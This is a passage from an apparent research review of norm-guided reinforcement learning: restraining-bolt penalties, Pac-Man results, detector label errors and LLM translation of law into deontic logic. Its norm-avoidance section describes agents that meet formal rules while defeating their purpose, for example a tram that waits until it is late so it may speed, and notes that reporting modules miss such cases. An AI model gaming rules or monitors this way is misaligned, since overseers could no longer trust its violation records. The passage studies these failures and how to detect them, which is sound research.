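A made-up version of the car example shows the effect of b. Avoiding collisions has rank 2 and following the passenger's instructions rank 1. Each norm can be violated once per trip. The parked car never collides, never follows instructions and earns nothing. The other car collides on 1% of trips, ignores instructions on 2% and earns 90% of the possible reward. Their scores are:

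| Policy | Formula | b = 10 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | b² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Drive | 0.99b² + 0.98b + 0.9 | 109.7 | 9,998.9 |

Driving scores higher than staying parked when the base b is 10, and lower when b is 100. The ranking switches at about b = 99.

A low base can also be very permissive. In the example, with b = 10, driving would score higher than staying parked even if the car collided on one trip in ten. A safer driving policy would score higher still, but the program can only choose from the policies it has found, so a designer has to check the actual collision rates before accepting the highest-scoring policy. The method also works with other scores, so a designer could reject any policy above a certain collision rate.

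Changing b does not require new training, because the program can recompute the scores from the recorded results. Neufeld and colleagues did this for a set of norms that required Pac-Man to eat a ghost early in the game and, with lower priority, forbade him to eat orange ghosts. Raising b led to penalties that improved compliance with the first norm only slightly but considerably increased violations of the second.

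### What the networks receive

Neufeld and colleagues used two standard learning methods, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A DQN is a neural network that takes a description of the state and estimates the Q-value of each action. PPO trains a network to output the probability of each action, and limits how far a single update can change those probabilities.

Both networks also receive the current state of every automaton in the restraining bolt. Each automaton state has its own input, which is 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. For example, if an automaton for a deadline has the states idle, pending and violated, the inputs 0, 1, 0 mean that the duty is pending. Ten such automata add only 30 inputs, but they could multiply the number of rows in a table of Q-values by more than a thousand.

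The agents played Pac-Man in a maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. Four norms, in various combinations, made up six sets:

- "Vegan" forbids eating ghosts.
- A permission allows Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts. Together with "vegan" it forms the "vegetarian" set.
- "Hungry" requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100.
- "Penalty" requires him to stop for one turn after eating a ghost, as a contrary-to-duty obligation.

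For each set, the program ran 100 trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000 and a base of 10, using earlier results to help choose promising values. In each trial it trained five agents and tested each on 1,000 games. The best-scoring penalties for each set could have scored well partly by luck, so Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new agents with them and tested each on 10,000 games.

For the vegan norm, the search settled on a penalty of 1,637, about eight times what a ghost is worth. Violations and scores both fell as the penalty rose, then levelled off. The researchers also ran the search on the merchant game with ordinary Q-learning. The penalties differed from those in the 2025 calculation, but the resulting behaviour was the same.

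The search needs much less memory than the calculation but a lot of computing time. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, so training 500 agents takes about 2,500 hours, or more than 100 days, on one core, though the trials can run in parallel. Neufeld and colleagues expect larger sets of norms to need only a modest number of extra trials, but they have not tested this beyond a few norms.

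### Results in Pac-Man

These are the averages per game over the 20 final agents. "Forbidden ghosts" means orange ones under the vegetarian norms and all ghosts otherwise:

| Norms | Learner | "Hungry" violations | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.647 | 3.712 | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.727 | 3.644 | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
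| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 89.9% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 87.7% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.121 | – | 82.4% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83.2% | 1,441 |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18.1% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 81.7% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | DQN | 0.173 | 0.206 | 89.4% | 1,223 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | PPO | 0.048 | 0.400 | 86.4% | 1,194 |
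| Hungry, vegan, penalty | DQN | 0.119 | 0.860 | 77.4% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan, penalty | PPO | 0.033 | 1.099 | 90.0% | 1,030 |

Agents without norms ate an average of about 3.7 of the four ghosts they could eat in each game. With the vegan norm, they averaged between 0.005 and 0.009 and won more often. These results are strong for a game with randomly moving ghosts. Each row of results covers 200,000 test games, so the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance in the test games.

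Under the vegetarian norms, PPO ate fewer orange ghosts than DQN, but also far fewer blue ghosts, which the norms permitted it to eat. It ate 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.90 for DQN and about 1.8 for PPO without norms. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble using the features they chose to tell the ghosts apart, as Neufeld's linear agent did in 2022.

Schiehl's networks had failed in the full-sized maze, but the two results are hard to compare. The new maze is smaller, and the new networks received 83 prepared features, such as the location of the nearest food, and trained for 2.5 to 20 million steps.

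### When the norms conflict

"Hungry" and "vegan" contradict each other, and "hungry" ranks higher, so Pac-Man should eat one ghost early on and no more. PPO came close, with an average of 1.03 ghosts. It broke "hungry" in about 4% of games and ate more than one ghost in 5.6%.

DQN won only 18% of games and broke the higher-ranked norm, "hungry", in 41%. It ate 0.093 ghosts per game, so it ate a ghost in at most 9% of games. In the remaining half, Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor violated "hungry", which is possible only if his score never reached 100. The restraining bolt recorded no violation in those games because the deadline never arrived, so the violation rate alone would make it look as if DQN obeyed the norm in 59% of games.

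With the contrary-to-duty obligation added, DQN's violations of "hungry" dropped to 12% of games, and it ate 0.86 ghosts per game. A duty to pause probably didn't make the conflict easier to learn. This set of norms had its own penalty search, so different penalties may explain the improvement. DQN always stopped after eating a ghost, and PPO failed to stop about once in every 340 ghosts. But Pac-Man loses only a turn by stopping, whereas the merchant had to give up all its goods, so this is an easy test of whether an agent will meet a contrary-to-duty obligation.

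"Hungry" and the vegetarian norms do not conflict, because eating a blue ghost in time satisfies both. DQN still missed the deadline in 17% of games and ate 0.21 orange ghosts per game. Neufeld and colleagues also report an alternative set of penalties that reduced these figures to 8% and 0.05. The first set was therefore not the best, and averaging over five agents per trial may not be enough to identify the best set reliably.

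### Learning from images

In another experiment, DQN learned from pictures of the game. The program reduced each picture to a small greyscale image and combined two consecutive frames so that the network could detect movement. Convolutional layers, which find patterns in images, processed the frames, and the network then combined their output with the states of the automata.

Under the vegan norm, these agents ate only 0.0009 ghosts per game, even fewer than the agents with prepared features. Under the vegetarian norms, they ate 0.10 orange ghosts per game, about twice as many as those agents, because scared ghosts turn so pale that their colours are hard to distinguish. With "hungry" alone, they missed the deadline in 14% of games and won 65%, although in the best trial they missed it in only 7% and won 86%.

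Agents trained on the other sets, which combine "hungry" with the vegan or vegetarian norms, did not play well. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between cause and penalty. An agent that fails to eat a ghost loses reward only when its score reaches 100, many moves later, whereas eating a ghost brings a penalty at once. They suggest giving the agent intermediate rewards, but existing techniques for this would need to be adapted to norms.

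The images also replaced only part of the agent's information, because the automata still received correct labels from the game's program, such as whether Pac-Man had just eaten a blue ghost. A robot would have to work out these labels from its camera, and Neufeld and colleagues expect labelling mistakes to slow learning and produce worse policies.

### Comparison with answer set programming

Two earlier methods use answer set programming to plan around violations: policy fixes, which correct a trained agent, and OFTEN-DEEPRL, which builds such corrections into a neural network's policy. Neufeld and colleagues compare their results with published figures for both:

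| Method | Vegan: games won | Score | Violations | Vegetarian: games won | Score | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fixes | 88% | 793 | 0.19 | 74% | 900 | 0.05 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 89% | 825 | 0.06 | 88% | 1,139 | 0.03 |
| Restraining bolt, DQN | 93% | 869 | 0.009 | 90% | 1,214 | 0.053 |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | 89% | 839 | 0.005 | 88% | 963 | 0.024 |

Both restraining-bolt agents had far fewer violations and higher scores under the vegan norm. Under the vegetarian norm, DQN had the highest score but also slightly more violations than any other method. PPO had the fewest violations but scored 176 points less than OFTEN-DEEPRL.

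Results for policy fixes depend heavily on the setting. When Adam and Eiter tested them in a larger maze under the vegetarian norms, Pac-Man ate almost no forbidden ghosts and won about 90% of his games. Ghosts are easier to avoid in a larger maze, and the underlying policy also differed.

The restraining-bolt agents also trained on more samples, but each training step is much faster because no solver has to plan ahead. They also don't need a hand-written model of how the ghosts move. The comparison covers only the two simplest sets of norms, since the planning methods could not represent the deadline in "hungry". Policy fixes have an advantage when a new norm is added after training, because a deep restraining-bolt agent then has to train again, possibly after another search for penalties.

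## How an agent can avoid penalties without respecting the norm

An agent can defeat the purpose of a norm and still have zero violations, because the count depends on how the rules were written and how the situations were labelled.

### Making an exception apply

Suppose a tram must not exceed the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. In DDL, this takes a ban and a defeater:

$$
\begin{aligned}
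\text{ban}: &\quad \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{speeding} \\
\text{exception}: &\quad \textit{late} \leadsto_O \textit{speeding}
\end{aligned}
$$

The tram earns more reward for carrying more passengers, so it can gain by waiting at a stop until it is late, picking up extra passengers and then speeding to make up the time. The prover correctly finds no violation, because the defeater blocks the ban on speeding when the tram is late. NGRL then gives no penalty, so the agent learns this plan if it earns the most reward.

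*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld et al., 2025) calls this norm avoidance, meaning that the agent follows the formal rules but circumvents their purpose. The tram example comes from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, where Alcaraz develops the idea. He had met the problem while testing π-NoCCHIO, his architecture for agents supervised by several stakeholders. He compares norm avoidance to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly so that they could go outside. Those who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did not exploit the rules by walking it. People can lie about such reasons, but Alcaraz argues that an artificial agent cannot have insincere intentions, and he judges it by the alternatives it had.

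His method separates doing what a norm forbids from violating the norm. The compliance function C is −1 when the agent's behaviour does not match the norm, even if an exception excuses it, and 0 otherwise. Another function, D, is −1 while something defeats the norm, and 0 otherwise. A violation is then

$$V = \min(0,\; C - D)$$

For the tram, this gives:

| Behaviour | C | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|
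| Keeps to the limit while on schedule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speeds while on schedule | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Speeds while late | −1 | −1 | 0 |

An NGRL agent learns only from V, so it treats speeding while late the same as keeping to the limit. In principle, a supervisor could also compute D from SPINdle's log.

By Alcaraz's definition, an agent avoids a norm if it does what the norm forbids while an exception applies, unless it has one of these excuses:

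1. Something other than the agent made the exception apply, and the agent had no compliant way to reach one of its goals.
2. The exception came into force while the agent was pursuing a goal by fully compliant means, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

Taken literally, the published definition requires both excuses. But Alcaraz classifies behaviour with only one as correct, so he must mean that either is enough. He also cites avoidable deadlocks in Neufeld's experiments as cases of norm avoidance, but these do not fit the definition because the agent violated norms to which no exception applied.

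### Who caused the exception?

To apply the definition, the agent has to learn which actions lead to an exception. Ordinary Q-learning is misleading here because it sums the signals from every step, and D stays at −1 while the exception lasts. Suppose an obstacle already blocks the road, and a car can reach its destination in three steps or six. Without discounting, the totals for D are −3 and −6, so a car that takes the longer route appears to be responsible for the exception.

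Alcaraz corrects this by passing back the worst single value instead of the sum:

$$Q_x(s,a,n) \leftarrow Q_x(s,a,n) + \alpha\left(\min\Bigl(x(s,a,s',n),\ \max_{a'} Q_x(s',a',n)\Bigr) - Q_x(s,a,n)\right)$$

Here n is the norm and x stands for C, D or V. Both routes now have a value of −1. However, ten violations count the same as one, so Alcaraz allows a version that adds them up for V when their number or duration matters.

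An agent is responsible for the defeat of norm n if it takes action a in state s although some other action b was better in this respect:

$$Q_D(s,b,n) > Q_D(s,a,n)$$

For the tram, leaving on time has a value of 0 and waiting has a value of −1, so a tram that waits is responsible for the exception. For the car at the obstacle, every action has a value of −1, so the car is not responsible. The agent remembers whether it was responsible, and another function, C†, penalises later non-compliance only if it was. The agent can learn the values for C† only after it has learned those for C and D.

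The test is strict enough to hold a tram responsible for running late if it waited for a passenger in a wheelchair, because waiting slightly raised the chance of lateness. The tram would then have to keep to the limit for the rest of the journey, although most people would excuse it. Small errors in the learned values could also make an agent responsible for exceptions it did nothing to cause.

### Six test cases

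Alcaraz compares three ways of ranking the agent's objectives. Lex first minimises violations, then minimises non-compliance that the agent is responsible for, and then maximises reward. Lex-C adds two objectives before reward: reaching as many goals as possible, and complying even when an exception applies. Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C but excuses an agent that caused the exception on a compliant path to another goal. Unlike Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O need someone to specify the goals.

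He tested them on six small examples and included an agent that only maximises reward:

| Situation | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road, with no detour | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An obstacle blocks the road, with a longer detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent may buy from the national grid only if it underuses a shared energy pool | Use the optimal amount and buy nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
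| The same agent can underuse the pool by sharing with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram can wait until it is late, then speed | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tram can wait at a busy stop to serve more people | Wait, then shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The car did not put the obstacle there, so the pavement and the detour differ only in reward, and Lex chooses the pavement. Lex-C does not buy energy after sharing because sharing made the agent responsible for the exception.

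The scores of 1, 4, 5 and 6 out of 6 show that the rankings do what Alcaraz intended, but not how well the methods would work elsewhere, because he designed the cases himself and left out chance. The reward-only agent is also a weak comparison because it ignores the norms. An ordinary NGRL agent would be a fairer one. Based on working through the cases by hand, this agent would not speed while on schedule, but in both tram cases it would wait and then speed whenever that earned more.

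### When avoidance is legitimate

The energy-sharing case depends on a moral judgement. Alcaraz thinks the agent should help its neighbours and then buy energy, but he suggests Lex-C to anyone who disagrees. He also argues that people have a right to adopt a dog even if they do it only so they can go outside, whereas artificial agents have no rights and should behave ideally.

This standard is too strict for exceptions that people are supposed to use. Suppose a city bans cars from its centre unless the driver buys a permit. If a delivery agent buys one only to lift the ban, the definition counts its trip as norm avoidance, even though the city sells permits for that purpose. Alcaraz acknowledges that, without more expert knowledge, a program cannot easily tell exceptions from prima facie obligations, which hold only until something more important outweighs them. The designer would have to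 mark which exceptions an agent may bring about on purpose.

Whether a supervisor detects norm avoidance also depends on how the norm is worded. The tram's norm could instead be $\neg\textit{late} \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{speeding}$, which bans speeding only when the tram is not late. No defeater would then block anything, so a supervisor that computed D from SPINdle's log would not detect the avoidance. The definition also doesn't cover an agent that keeps a deadline from arriving, like the Pac-Man agents that had to eat a ghost by the time they scored 100 points but never scored that many. Two agents could also collaborate, for instance if one tram delayed another so that the second could speed. Alcaraz leaves such collaboration to future work and says that no existing method guarantees that agents won't avoid norms.

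### Wrong labels

The prover can also produce a wrong verdict when the labels are wrong. Neufeld and colleagues used games that supplied correct labels, and they concede that relying on correct labels would be a strong assumption for many real-world problems.

Consider a car that may turn right on red only if nothing is within a metre. Suppose it makes 1,000 such turns in training, and on 100 of them another object is too close. The detector notices 90 of these objects, and it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the clear turns:

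| | Detector reports an object | Detector reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Object within a metre | 90 deserved penalties | 10 missing penalties |
| Nothing within a metre | 45 unjust penalties | 855 turns rightly without a penalty |

The detector is right 94.5% of the time, yet a third of the 135 penalties are unjust.

How much harm this does depends on how the agent weighs penalties. Suppose the car's own state correctly shows whether the way is clear, and each penalty is −1. With a 5% error rate, a clear turn has an expected penalty of −0.05, while waiting has none. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning gives strict priority to avoiding penalties, so the car would never turn right on red, even when the norm permits it.

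A weighted sum tolerates some errors. If turning at once is worth 3 points more than waiting and the penalty is r, the car turns on a clear road when 0.05r < 3 and waits for a cyclist when 0.9r > 3. Any penalty between about 3.4 and 60 gives the right behaviour in both cases. The size of the penalty therefore matters again, because a designer who sets it above 60 to be safe will get a car that always waits.

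These calculations assume the errors are random. If the ten missed objects are all cyclists at night, the car never receives a penalty for turning into a cyclist in the dark, and changing the size of the penalty can't correct that. If the designer tests the trained car with the same detector, the test will miss those collisions as well, so some of the test labels have to come from another source, such as a person watching recordings.

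A detector's errors have longer-lasting effects when penalties depend on history. If the detector wrongly reports a parcel as delivered, the automaton returns to its idle state. The courier can then keep the parcel past the deadline without a penalty, even if every later label is correct.

### Mistakes in translating the law

Correct labels do not help if the rules are wrong or incomplete, and writing rules is slow. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day. They tested whether large language models could do some of the encoding.

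They used part of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code that deals with customer complaints. In the basic set-up, a model received step-by-step instructions, three worked examples and one short passage to translate into DDL rules. Horner and colleagues also tried giving a model all the passages at once, and fine-tuning one, which means training it further, on 44 passages from other sections. They compared the output with an existing expert encoding, in which they counted 52 rules:

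| Model | Rules produced | Same conclusion as an expert rule | Same conditions too | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 44 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 42 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 30 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 45 | 41 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

Precision is the share of the model's rules that fully match an expert rule, and recall is the share of expert rules that the model reproduced. In this comparison, the models always correctly identified whether something was obligatory, forbidden or permitted. They more often got the conditions wrong, which would penalize a learning agent in the wrong situations.

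Some of the mismatches were not the models' mistakes. The code requires a supplier to explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer asks for urgent treatment. The expert encoding left this out, so a model that included it lost precision. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Errors in translating the rules on closing complaints could change what an agent is penalized for in training. A supplier may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. One translation included all the permissions but omitted the general ban on closing complaints. An agent trained on it could close every complaint without a penalty, because permissions alone do not prohibit anything. Another translation, from an early version of the prompt, turned the permission into a duty, so an agent would lose reward for leaving a complaint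 open after the customer had agreed to close it.

The models also handled cross-references badly. They created a proposition meaning that the supplier had complied with clause (c), but did not use it when they translated clause (c). Unless someone links it to that translation, the prover cannot derive the proposition, and the permission that depends on it never applies.

It is hard to say how good a translation has to be, because experts disagree too. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act into DDL. Only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After the coders settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. The models' recall of up to 69% compares well with that, although the texts and measures differ. Only a court can give an authoritative reading, and only of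 the provisions that decide a case.

Extracting exceptions from people's decisions does not remove the ambiguity. Alcaraz ran two versions of his algorithm ARIA on 200 decisions from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. In one of the resulting graphs, a difference in the number of children could outweigh the fact that the people spared were crossing legally, while in the other nothing could. Both versions predicted 98.4% of the test decisions correctly, so a person would have to decide which norm the car should follow.

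### Numbers without reasons

Even when the rules and labels are right, the trained policy does not contain the reasons for them. Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz raised this objection in 2017 to ethical utility functions, which score behaviour with a number. Neufeld reports that they argued that a utility function alone cannot represent the subtleties of many legal systems, and that any fault in the function would be difficult or impossible to identify by examining the policy. They proposed combining explicit norms with learning from observed behaviour, partly to make such systems more accountable.

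Neufeld accepts that the objection also applies to penalties that a designer specifies. Writing the norms in DDL partly answers it, because anyone who knows the notation can read and criticise the rules. But the agent acts on its Q-values, which do not show which norm it risks violating or separate the likelihood of a violation from its timing. With a penalty of −1 and γ = 0.9, a normative Q-value of −0.9 could mean that a violation is certain at the next step or that there is a 90% chance of one now.

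Neufeld responds with a reporting module, which reruns the supervisor whenever the agent chooses an action with a stored violation count above 0. Its report lists the facts, the norms, and each available action's number of violations. If the pacifist merchant fights bandits, an auditor can use the report to see that this was a breach because the bandits' attack triggered a duty to negotiate, which fighting does not meet.

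The report does not show why the merchant learned to fight, because it would be identical for different causes. In Neufeld's experiment, the cause was the equal penalty for fighting and unloading. But a merchant might also fight because it had rarely tried unloading, or because faulty labels had hidden the attacks during training. To find the cause, someone would have to examine the Q-values and training records, or change one thing at a time and retrain the agent.

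Sometimes the auditor knows that an action was wrong, but the supervisor finds no violation when it runs again. Neufeld concludes that either whatever raised the alarm is at fault, or the norms or the encoding are too permissive.

The module would produce no report for the tram that makes itself late, the car that hits an undetected cyclist while turning or the agent that closes every complaint, because the violation count is 0 in each case. A designer could detect the tram's behaviour by extending the module to record every exception that the agent helped to bring about. Checking a random sample of labels by hand might reveal the missed cyclists. Someone would find the missing ban on closing complaints only by comparing the rules with the original code or noticing what the agent was doing to customers.
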